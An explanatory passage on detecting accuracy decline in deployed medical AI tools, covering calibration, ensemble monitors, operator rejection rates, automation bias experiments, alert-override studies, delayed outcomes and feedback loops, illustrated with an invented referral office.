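If harder letters then arrive, and the tool assigns a probability of 0.99 to 100 letters, 0.90 to 60 and 0.56 to 40, the average falls to 87.7%. As long as the probabilities still match how often the tool is right, the office has a good estimate of its accuracy on the same day.

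After an update, the model's probabilities may no longer match its accuracy. For example, the new version might still give 120, 60 and 20 letters the same three probabilities, but be right on only 93% of the letters at 0.99 and 85% of those at 0.90. True accuracy would then be about 87%, but the office would see an estimate of 92% every day until the clinics reported which letters were right.

Some methods use a cutoff instead of the average. The office finds the stated probability that 92% of its reference proposals exceed, then estimates accuracy on later days as the share of proposals above that cutoff. This works even if the model has always been overconfident, because the reference period already includes the overconfidence. Like the average, it fails if the overconfidence changes.

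After an update, the office has to recheck calibration on letters with reference answers before it can keep using either estimate. This requires some of the expert scoring that the estimate was meant to avoid, although a few hundred scored letters may support the estimate for several months if there are no further updates. Some offices can't use the method because their tool returns a clinic's name without a probability.

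### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

Disagreement with other models can substitute for a confidence score when the supplier doesn't provide one. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, note that nearly all confidence techniques need access to a model's internals, which commercial suppliers rarely allow. Their group at Stanford University built the Ensemble Monitoring Model to monitor radiology software that detects bleeding in the brain.

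The group trained five models of different designs to do the same task as the product they wanted to monitor. Each model receives the same scan as the product and gives its own answer. The monitor's score is the percentage of the five models that agree with the product. Cutoffs on this score sort the product's answers into increased, similar or decreased confidence, and the radiologist can look more closely at those with decreased confidence.

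The researchers tested the method on more than 2,900 CT scans, using it to monitor one FDA-cleared commercial product and one open-source model. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that agreement justified more confidence in the product's answer in more than half of cases. In 4% of cases, the product was wrong and the monitor failed to detect the error.

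That 4% is a share of all cases, so the monitor may miss a much larger share of the errors. If a product were wrong on 10% of scans, for example, a monitor that missed errors in 4% of all scans would miss 40% of the errors.

When the product reported a bleed, warnings improved relative accuracy by up to 38%, with fewer than 1% false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the benefit of warnings depended on how common bleeds were. The warnings helped on balance at rates typical of emergency departments. Among inpatients and outpatients, where bleeds are rarer, the product was already right so often that the extra review work outweighed the benefit of catching its errors. A referral office would face the same trade-off with a tool that is right 92% of the time, and would have to set its cutoffs using its own letters.

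Using four or five models worked best, and training on more than about a quarter of the full set brought little gain. The monitor performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups. Fang and colleagues think this is probably because the training data included too few people from some groups, or because the training and test populations differed. The monitor also needs labelled examples for each new task, so a hospital still needs reference answers once, before monitoring starts.

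The study tested whether the monitor could pick out doubtful individual scans, not whether it could detect that a product had become worse. Fang and colleagues say the method can identify declining performance in real time. Stanford Medicine says more cautiously that it could help detect drift from new scanners or changing patients. Plotting average agreement over time would be the natural way to detect such drift, but the reported results include no case in which a product declined and the monitor raised an alarm.

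### When the models make the same mistake

The monitor's errors usually came from scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with a very faint bleed or something that closely resembles one. The five models and the product tended to misread the same images, so agreement was high even though the readings were wrong.

The same can happen over time. Suppose the referral office runs a second model beside its tool and records how often the two propose different clinics. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. But a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee low error rates, because both models can choose the same wrong clinic. The figures below are shares of all letters. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two models always choose the same wrong clinic when both are wrong.

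| | Tool wrong | Second model wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8% | 10% | 2% | 14% |
| Only the tool gets worse | 13% | 10% | 2% | 19% |
| Both get worse on the same letters | 13% | 15% | 7% | 14% |

In the second row, the tool's accuracy falls by five points and disagreement rises by the same amount. In the third row, accuracy also falls by five points, but disagreement doesn't change.

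An update to the tool alone would usually look like the second row, so a second model is a useful guard against a supplier's changes. But if both products send their text to the same hosted language model, one change by its supplier could affect both at once. Choosing a second model from a different company reduces that risk, but gives little protection against faults in the letters themselves. If the scanner drops the second page of a referral, both models will receive the same incomplete letter and may well recommend the same wrong clinic.

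## What operator rejections reveal and hide

The referral office's coordinator already checks each of the tool's proposals against the letter, and the software records her decision the same day. If the tool starts to make more mistakes, she will probably change more of its proposals. The size of the increase depends on what share of the mistakes she notices, which the office usually doesn't know.

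### From errors to rejections

An operator can reject a wrong recommendation or a right one, and the rejection rate counts both:

rejection rate = (error rate × chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation) + (accuracy × chance of rejecting a right one)

If the coordinator rejects 50% of wrong proposals and 4% of right ones, the rejection rate is 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.04 = 7.7% before the update and 0.13 × 0.50 + 0.87 × 0.04 = 10.0% after it.

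The error rate rose by five percentage points, but the rejection rate rose by only 2.3. Operators reject 50% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones, so each extra point of error adds 0.46 points to the rejection rate. If an operator rejected right and wrong recommendations equally often, the rejection rate wouldn't change with accuracy.

A smaller change takes more cases to detect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the office needs about 2,400 cases in each period, or 12 days of letters, compared with 586 for direct scoring. Because the reference period already holds 5,600 letters, about 1,640 new ones are enough. The office collects that many in eight days, well before the clinics' first verdicts.

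This calculation assumes that the coordinator is as alert after the update as before it. The last column shows the result if she instead catches only 25% of the errors.

| | Before the update | After, equally alert | After, less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 8% | 13% | 13% |
| Wrong proposals rejected per day | 8 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Wrong proposals accepted per day | 8 | 13 | 19.5 |
| Right proposals rejected per day | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
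| Rejection rate | 7.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

A manager who saw only the rejection rate would conclude that the update had improved the tool, although the coordinator now accepts more than twice as many wrong proposals as before. If the coordinator caught 32% of the errors, the rate would stay at 7.7%.

She could miss more errors if the explanations become more fluent or if the errors appear in letters she has learned to trust. The new errors might also be more plausible, such as recommending a neighbouring clinic instead of an obviously wrong one.

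The office can learn more from the same records by checking which proposals she changes. Suppose the ten extra errors each day are all proposals to send letters to neurology. If she still catches half the errors, she rejects about six neurology proposals a day instead of one, and the rejection rate for that clinic rises from 7.7% to 24%. Three days of letters are enough to detect that rise. The clinics she chooses instead also help explain the change. If she redirects most of these letters to the new headache clinic, the tool probably has no information about that clinic.

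### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two recent experiments measured how clinicians make decisions when the advice on their screen is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real cases, and decided separately whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw a version that withheld potentially harmful predictions and told them the model deferred to them.

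When the model was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. The 95% intervals were wide (47–75% and 36–65%), but the drop was statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed. Each decision was a yes or a no, so being right in these cases meant rejecting the model's recommendation. In the formula's terms, these clinicians rejected about half of the wrong recommendations they saw.

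Withholding the harmful predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they had without AI, especially if the clinicians had never used AI in their practice. The study also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no live system could do.

A tool that withholds doubtful recommendations also changes its own rejection rate. On a normal day, the referral tool gives 20 of its 200 letters a stated probability of only 0.56, and those 20 letters contain about nine of its 16 errors. If the supplier withheld these 20 proposals, the error rate among those still displayed would fall to 4% and the rejection rate to 5.8%, although the model's accuracy would not have changed.

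*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with a language model. The resulting paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a single-blind trial in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025, with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, 44 participants worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model.

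*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that doctors who got flawed suggestions scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower than those who got correct ones. This gap probably overstates the harm of wrong advice, because correct advice may have raised the comparison group's scores. Without a group that worked alone, the trial can't separate the two effects. It also can't show whether the training reduced automation bias, because every participant received the training.

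Neither experiment involved administrative staff or followed anyone for months. A coordinator who has seen thousands of correct proposals may check less carefully than a doctor who knows that researchers are watching. Applying the 50% from these studies to an office is therefore risky, and the office has to measure its own figure.

### What else moves the rate

The rejection rate can also change while accuracy stays the same. The chances in this table are invented, and the tool's error rate is 8% in every row.

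| Situation | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 4% | 7.7% |
| New coordinator, unsure of the clinics | 40% | 8% | 10.6% |
| Heavy workload | 30% | 2% | 4.2% |
| New screen that requires a form for each rejection | 40% | 1% | 4.1% |
| Distrust after an announced update | 50% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

Distrust produces the same 10.0% rejection rate as the faulty update, even though the tool makes no extra errors. The office can partly separate the two causes by announcing the update a week before installing it. If the rate rises on the day of the announcement, the new software can't be the cause. The random split used in a limited rollout separates the two causes better.

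*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital network, between January and June 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable and three rose sharply. The average override rate was almost the same in the two groups, at 95.0% and 95.3%, so it would not have singled out the rising alerts.

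One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, until it accounted for almost 10% of overridden alerts. Technical staff found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. Interviews also showed that many of the site's nurses were new and that nurses regarded infection surveillance as someone else's job. The site also had more complex patients and infection rules than other sites. The team did not measure how much each factor contributed. It recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead.

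In the same study, staff overrode one alert because it came at the wrong time. The alert warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines, and they took no action in 99% of its 303,166 appearances. It often appeared when a doctor opened the medication review before the pharmacist had finished, so it could be correct but useless to the doctor. If the office counted every rejection as an error, it would mistake a scheduling problem for a fault in the model.

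### When operators reject almost everything

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. All five studies that examined adverse drug events found more of them after inappropriate overrides. Most of the alerts came from older prescribing systems, so the rates may not apply to newer tools.

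A high override rate is a poor measure of whether the alerts are right. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Comparing only the override rates would have made the two types of alert look equally unreliable.

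Habitual rejection also makes a decline almost impossible to detect from the rejection rate. Suppose operators reject 95% of wrong recommendations and 90% of right ones. If the system's error rate rises from 8% to 13%, the rejection rate rises only from 90.4% to 90.65%. To detect that change, the office would need about 215,000 cases in each period, so each period would last almost three years at 200 cases a day. Habitual acceptance causes the same problem, because in both cases the operators' decisions hardly depend on whether the recommendation is right.

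### Reasons and comments

Recording a reason for each rejection can separate errors from the other causes, but only if operators give a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Users chose no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician disagreed. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters, such as a repeated letter.

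The reasons that doctors can select when they override an alert also affect what rejections reveal. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of the overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These answers postpone a decision and don't show whether the doctor thought the alert was right. In some of the 98 typed comments, doctors disagreed with the recommendation.

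The referral office's list of rejection reasons should distinguish at least between a wrong clinic, an incomplete letter, a clinic with no capacity and a local rule that the tool doesn't follow. Choosing a reason takes a few seconds. If the office makes the field compulsory, some operators will pick the first option every time, and others may accept a doubtful proposal to avoid giving a reason.

Typed comments take more work to read but can reveal faults missing from the list. The most detailed study of them concerns rule-based alerts at Partners HealthCare, the Boston network that also monitored how often its alerts fired. A student had noticed by chance that some override comments expressed strong frustration. The system kept such comments for audit, though clinicians sometimes wrote them as if addressing a reader. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether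 the complaints were justified.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules displayed at least one alert. The researchers studied the 120 rules with at least ten comments, 36,369 comments in total. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if the system had displayed even one alert contrary to that logic. It counted as improvable if the logic ignored an important fact in the chart. A second reviewer assessed each classification.

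Sixty-two rules were broken, 13 could be improved, and no fault was found in the other 45. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 27% of all rules that had displayed an alert, far more than the researchers had expected.

The comments often helped staff find the cause. One alert was meant for patients on the heart drug digoxin whose potassium was low or had not been measured for 90 days. Doctors complained that it appeared even when the result was normal. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After staff corrected the rule, the number of alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another alert recommended a beta blocker to patients who already took one, carvedilol, because the rule left out that drug's class.

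Aaron and colleagues then tested three ways to rank the rules, so that a team with little time could check the most suspicious ones first. The AUC measures how well each ranking separated the 75 faulty rules from the 45 others.

| Ranking by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert displayed | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with angry wording | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

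Ranking rules by the number of comments per alert was no better than chance, since a random order would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20. The study did not test the rejection rate, which is a different measure. The angry-wording method used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance. The classifier performed slightly better, but someone first had to label ten comments for every rule, and the hospital decided not to continue with it.

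Reading every comment was feasible because the comments averaged 25 characters and the 120 rules drew about 55 a day. The network now emails all comments from the previous 24 hours to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

The AUCs probably overstate how well the two better methods perform. The reviewer chose which rules to investigate based on their comments, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the wording of the comments partly predicts that choice. One misfire was also enough to count a rule as "broken", though the rule could be right most of the time. On the other hand, the 27% is a minimum, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

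Unlike a control chart, comments can expose a rule that has been wrong since its first day but whose firing rate has never changed. A referral tool built on a language model has no single rule to correct, but ten comments about a missing second page would still lead the office to check the scanner.

### Recommendations that never appeared

Operators can only reject or comment on what they see. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* concludes that an alert's failure to appear is particularly hard to detect. A recent case of drug theft had this problem.

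According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a nurse at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, took fentanyl left over from operations between March and June 2025, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The hospital used Sentri7, monitoring software meant to flag missing drugs. Around 30 June, co-workers noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. The hospital then audited four months of his records and found about five instances of missing drugs that the software had not flagged. It also found other inconsistencies that the software should have flagged, according to an order by the state nursing board.

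The cause of the failure is not public. The board's order said Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which makes Sentri7, told reporters that the software has no such phase because it trains on nine to 12 months of past data at each new hospital. She was not discussing Erlanger specifically. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins Medicine suggested that such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. A consultant suspected user error. The hospital declined to comment, and the company said it remained confident in the software.

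The Erlanger case is evidence that the software missed thefts, but not necessarily that it got worse, because nothing public indicates that it had worked better there before. CBS News also reports that the earlier study, in which software found all 22 nurses already known to have diverted drugs, tested the same product under a former name. The study's main author worked for the company that owned the product at the time.

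The rejection rate can fall because a system is missing more real cases. Suppose drug-diversion software produces 20 alerts a month, of which investigators confirm 12 and dismiss 8, a rejection rate of 40%. Then the data feed from the operating rooms fails, and the software stops producing the 8 alerts a month that came from there, 4 real and 4 false. Investigators now see 12 alerts and dismiss 4. The rejection rate has fallen to 33%, which looks like an improvement, but the software is missing 4 thefts a month that it used to catch.

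The referral tool proposes a clinic for every letter, so it can't miss a letter in this way. But if it also marked urgent letters, nothing would prompt the coordinator to check an urgent letter the tool had failed to mark. A call-prioritisation tool has the same weakness, because dispatchers look mainly at the callers near the top of the list.

Counts of alerts by department would reveal the failed feed in the example, but not an individual missed theft. To find one, the hospital needs evidence from outside the software, such as reports from colleagues or manual checks of randomly chosen records that triggered no alert. Manual checks are slow because most of these records contain nothing wrong. If one in 500 involved a theft, a reviewer who checked 20 records a week would find a theft about every six months.

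### Comparing operators

If several people use the tool, the overall rejection rate can change just because work moves between them. Suppose one coordinator rejects 5% of proposals and another rejects 12%. When the second handles 38% of the letters, the overall rate is 7.7%. If she covers for a colleague and handles 71%, it rises to 10.0%, although each coordinator's own rate is the same and the tool is no worse.

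Separate rates for each coordinator solve this problem, but they take longer to become reliable. A coordinator who handles 50 letters a day needs 48 days to reach 2,400. The letters should also reach coordinators at random, because someone who gets all the difficult ones will have good reason to reject more. Staff who suspect that managers will use the figures to judge them may reject whatever number seems safe.

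*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each clinician's rejections according to their ability. In its example, three clinicians receive the same recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two acceptances and one rejection, but only the first decision is reliable evidence about the recommendation.

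They distinguish five reasons for a rejection. The examples here are from the invented referral office.

| Reason | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient phoned to say that she has moved | Give the tool the missing information |
| Judgment | The letter describes a heart problem, and the tool proposed the lung clinic | Examine the model |
| Workflow | The proposed clinic's booking system is down | Leave the case out of the evidence on accuracy |
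| Protocol | A hospital rule sends all patients under 16 elsewhere | Add the rule to the system |
| Capability | A new coordinator doesn't know the proposed clinic | Train the coordinator |

In the proposal, κ is a clinician's ability in one area of work, from 0 to 1, and the weight of a clinician's rejection is β = β₀ + β₁κ. The model assumes that more able clinicians choose the better option more reliably. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2, and the two options differ in value by one unit. A rejection by a clinician with κ = 0.9 then has a weight of 2.3 and favours the alternative by odds of about 10 to 1. If κ is 0.1, the weight is 0.7 and the odds are about 2 to 1.

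Singh and colleagues are most concerned about *suppression bias*. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out, a system that learns from the raw count will stop making it. They say that in their own early work in a live service, recommendations gradually disappeared because the people who rejected them could not act on them. The team had also treated rejections as noise, averaged over clinicians of very different ability, and credited outcomes to actions without proper causal analysis.

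The proposal is hard to apply to monitoring. Clinicians don't label their rejections by type, so the system must infer both the type and the clinician's ability from patterns of behaviour. The researchers report no validation results yet, and they aim to retrain a recommender rather than detect its decline. Weights could even hide a decline. If a new coordinator handled most letters about children and the update mishandled those letters, giving that coordinator's rejections a low weight would discount the best evidence available. It is safer to keep the unweighted rates on the chart and use differences in experience to interpret them.

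### Measuring how carefully operators check

The time from display to decision roughly indicates how carefully the coordinator checks each proposal. If the median time to accept a proposal falls from 40 seconds to 12 while the rejection rate also falls, she may have stopped reading the letters. The log already contains this measure, so using it takes almost no extra work. But experienced staff also get faster, and a phone call can lengthen the recorded time for a careless decision. A fall in decision time is a reason to look further, but it can't establish how many errors she misses.

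Asking operators to decide before they see the tool's answer gives stronger evidence. Amoei and colleagues recommend this for every case, because a clinician who has seen the model's answer no longer provides an independent check. The referral office could do this for 20 randomly chosen letters a day. The coordinator would record her own choice, see the software's proposal, and then make a final decision.

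The rate at which the tool disagrees with her first choice rises more with the tool's errors than the rejection rate does. If she is wrong on 10% of letters, independently of the tool, and the two never make the same mistake, they disagree on 17.2% of letters before the update and 21.7% after it. Detecting that 4.5-point rise takes about 1,200 letters in each period, half as many as detecting the change in the rejection rate. At 20 letters a day, collecting 1,200 takes 60 days. The office also learns how often she gives up a correct first choice for a wrong proposal, which is a direct sign of automation bias.

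The coordinator's choice has to stay hidden from the tool as well. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial analysis of 58 cases in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

They also propose an audit that counts how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case. In their example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as often. If this share later rises, the clinician has become a weaker safeguard, even if the model's average accuracy has improved. The audit needs many scored cases. With the limit they suggest, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. The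 framework is conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own cases.

Known test cases directly measure the missing number in the formula. The office adds invented letters to the coordinator's queue, each with a deliberately wrong proposal, and counts how many of the proposals she rejects. The software must keep these letters from reaching a clinic, and staff should know that such tests take place. If the letters are too frequent or too obvious, she will check more carefully than usual and the result will be too high. Invented drug records with no wrong recommendation attached can also test whether diversion software raises an alert.

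With the result, the office can turn the formula round:

error rate = (rejection rate − chance of rejecting a right recommendation) ÷ (chance of rejecting a wrong one − chance of rejecting a right one)

After the update, the coordinator rejects 6.73% of proposals. If the office still assumes that she catches 50% of errors, it calculates an error rate of (0.0673 − 0.04) ÷ (0.50 − 0.04) = 5.9% and concludes that the tool has improved. She actually catches 25%, which gives an error rate of 13%.

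A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If she rejects 12 of 50 test letters, the 95% interval for her chance of catching an error runs from 14% to 37%, and the estimated error rate could be from 8% to 27%. With about 290 test letters, the range for the error rate would narrow to roughly 11% to 17%, provided the office also knew how often she rejects correct proposals. Testing her on that many letters, at five a day, would take two months.

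## Measuring accuracy against later outcomes

The rejection rate depends on how carefully the coordinator checks the tool's proposals, so the referral office can't use it alone to tell how often the tool is wrong. To measure accuracy, the office has to compare these proposals with reference answers, and every kind of reference answer has errors.

### Choosing a reference answer

| Reference answer | In the referral office | Arrives | How it errs |
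|---|---|---|---|
| Later event | The clinic confirms or redirects the referral | After 21 days | The clinic may keep a letter that belonged elsewhere, or redirect a right one because it is full |
| Colleague's decision | The coordinator's final choice | The same day | She saw the proposal before she decided |
| Expert review | A specialist reads the letter and names a clinic | Within days | Experts make mistakes and disagree |
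| Complaint | A patient or practice reports a wrong clinic | After days or months | Most people affected never complain |

Many later events are also decisions, so they are not fully objective measures of accuracy. Suppose an update raises the share of letters that the system sends to the wrong clinic from 8% to 13%. The clinics keep a fifth of the misdirected letters, to spare patients another wait, and redirect 2% of the correctly directed ones for lack of space. Counting every redirected letter as an error gives a rate of 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 8.2% before the update and 0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.02 = 12.1% after it. The rate before the update is almost right, because the missed errors and the false ones nearly cancel out, but the measured rise is 3.9 percentage points instead of 5.

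Checking recommendations against a colleague's decisions is fast and free, but it can be circular because the recommendations may influence those decisions. The less alert coordinator accepts 93.3% of proposals after the update, compared with 92.3% before. An office that treated her choices as correct would report that accuracy had risen by one percentage point, when it had fallen by five.

A decision by someone who never saw the tool's answer is more useful for measuring accuracy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the output of imaging software. Staff at each hospital inspect the disagreements. According to the review, the extraction can also be wrong, so the hospital has two systems to check.

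Complaints are the weakest basis for an error rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a count of incidents doesn't measure performance unless we also know how many opportunities there were for an incident and how likely someone was to record one. The paper discusses self-driving cars, where a company that drives more miles on harder roads will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. The same argument applies to any deployed system.

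If 2% of misdirected patients complain, the office gets about 10 complaints a month before the update and 16 after it. If the office adds a complaint form to its website and the share doubles to 4%, it gets 19 a month even though the tool hasn't changed. A complaint is still worth investigating because it can reveal a serious error in a single case.

### Waiting for the verdicts

The office needs 586 cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 92% to 87%. It collects them in three days but can't score the last of them until about day 24. With ten times as many letters, it would have enough cases on the first day but still couldn't finish scoring them until day 22.

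In some services, outcomes arrive too late to warn of a decline. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector on a simulated model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. The detector was set to raise an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that prove right, fell by more than 5%. With immediate outcomes, it raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised none before the simulation ended. Tests on the three most important inputs showed no significant change either.

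Scoring only the verdicts that have arrived so far can give a misleading error rate. In the example, every verdict takes 21 days, but suppose instead that the clinics answer some letters within a week. The tool's true error rate is 8% in both rows.

| Clinics' habit | Wrong letters answered in a week | Right letters answered in a week | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They return obvious mistakes at once | 8 of 16 | 37 of 184 | 18% |
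| They confirm simple letters at once | 3 of 16 | 110 of 184 | 3% |

The safest remedy is to score only letters whose 21 days have passed, and to report how many of those still have no verdict. The office can also compare first-week verdicts with those from the reference period. If the clinics return obvious mistakes at once, the faulty update would raise the first-week error rate from 18% to 27%, and the office would know two weeks sooner. But this comparison works only while the clinics return verdicts at the same pace. If a holiday halved the number of correct letters they confirmed in the first week, the error rate would rise to about 30% even if the tool had not changed.

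### Outcomes for only some of the cases

Even after 21 days, the clinics' verdicts don't cover all of the tool's proposals. When the coordinator changes a proposal, the letter goes to the clinic she chose, and that clinic judges her choice rather than the tool's.

If the office scores only the proposals the reviewer accepted, the tool's accuracy appears to be 95.7% instead of 92%, because she has already removed half the errors. If she began to catch 75% of the errors, the measured accuracy would rise to 97.8% even though the tool had not changed.

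Medical statisticians call a related problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually biopsy only patients who test positive, so they learn the true diagnosis mainly for those patients. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) connects this older problem with AI tools that influence which outcomes staff see.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports the same difficulty outside medicine. Practitioners said that their systems' own interventions hid the outcomes they needed. In four of the study's seven sessions, they also described organisational obstacles to recording outcomes systematically. Some practitioners asked the people affected whether an intervention had been appropriate. The referral office could likewise ask the practice that wrote a letter whether the patient reached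 the right clinic, although only some practices would reply.

### Recommendations that shape the record

A recommendation can also influence the outcome later used to judge its accuracy. Feng and colleagues mention that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a tool has labelled as likely to be readmitted.

A useless tool can look accurate if doctors act on its labels and so change the outcome used to measure it. Suppose 100 former patients return to an emergency department, and a tool has labelled 50 of them high-risk at random. Doctors who can't see the labels readmit 15 patients from each group. If the doctors can see the labels and readmit 25 of the labelled patients to be safe, the readmission rate is 50% in the labelled group and 30% in the other. The tool then appears to predict readmission, but only because its labels made the doctors more cautious.

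Record coding has the same weakness. If a coder accepts a suggested code without reading the notes, the suggestion becomes the official record and will be counted as correct when it is later compared with that record. In the referral office, a clinic might keep a doubtful letter because the tool's proposal is printed at the top. Hiding the recommendation from whoever provides the reference answer avoids this problem. The office can remove the proposal before it forwards the letter, but a coding department has to pay a second coder to work from the notes alone.

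### Warnings that prevent the event

Some tools predict an event so that staff can prevent it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

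The follow-up calls from the first section would have the same effect. Suppose the tool marks 100 discharged patients who each have a 30% risk of returning to hospital, and the nurses' calls prevent a third of the returns. The tool predicted 30 returns, but the hospital sees 20. If the nurses become more skilled and prevent half, the hospital sees 15, and the tool looks even less accurate.

Davis and colleagues warn that a hospital that updates a model on such outcomes may remove useful signals from it. After retraining, this tool would give the same patients a risk of 15%. The nurses would probably stop calling them, and about 30 would return.

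### Monitoring patients who received no extra care

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring only the patients who received standard care, since no additional treatment altered their outcomes. These patients are a biased sample, because staff tend to give standard care alone to low-risk patients. The method therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk instead of calculating one figure for the whole group.

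In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have a stated risk of 10%, the other 100 have a stated risk of 40%, and both figures are correct.

| | Staff call half of the high-risk patients | Staff call 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalled patients, low-risk and high-risk | 100 and 50 | 100 and 10 |
| Returns among all uncalled patients | 20% | 13% |
| Returns among uncalled low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
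| Returns among uncalled high-risk patients | 40% | 40% |

The overall figure falls as staff trust the tool more, but the figures for each risk level stay the same. The researchers track the risk-level figures with a version of CUSUM whose limit adjusts as the mix of untreated patients changes.

The method is valid if either of two assumptions holds. One is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that, among patients with the same stated risk, staff don't use unrecorded reasons that also affect the outcome to choose whom to treat. This assumption fails if nurses call the patients who sounded frail on the ward and nobody wrote this down. The method can account for frailty that staff recorded.

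The *constant selection bias* assumption allows for unrecorded reasons for calling patients, provided their effect doesn't change over time. Suppose patients with a stated risk of 40% do have a 40% risk, but the nurses call the frailest, so the risk among the uncalled patients is 34%. If the real risk rises to 50% and the gap stays at 6 points, the uncalled patients' risk rises to 44%. The chart understates the risk but correctly shows a 10-point rise. If the nurses lose faith in the tool at the same time and rely more on their own impressions, the gap might widen to 12 points. The chart would then show a rise of only 4 points, from 34% to 38%. In the researchers' worst simulation of this kind, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

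Feng and colleagues tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients who got at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as having received extra care. The researchers trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used 200 patients to set up the chart, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested the change had begun in May.

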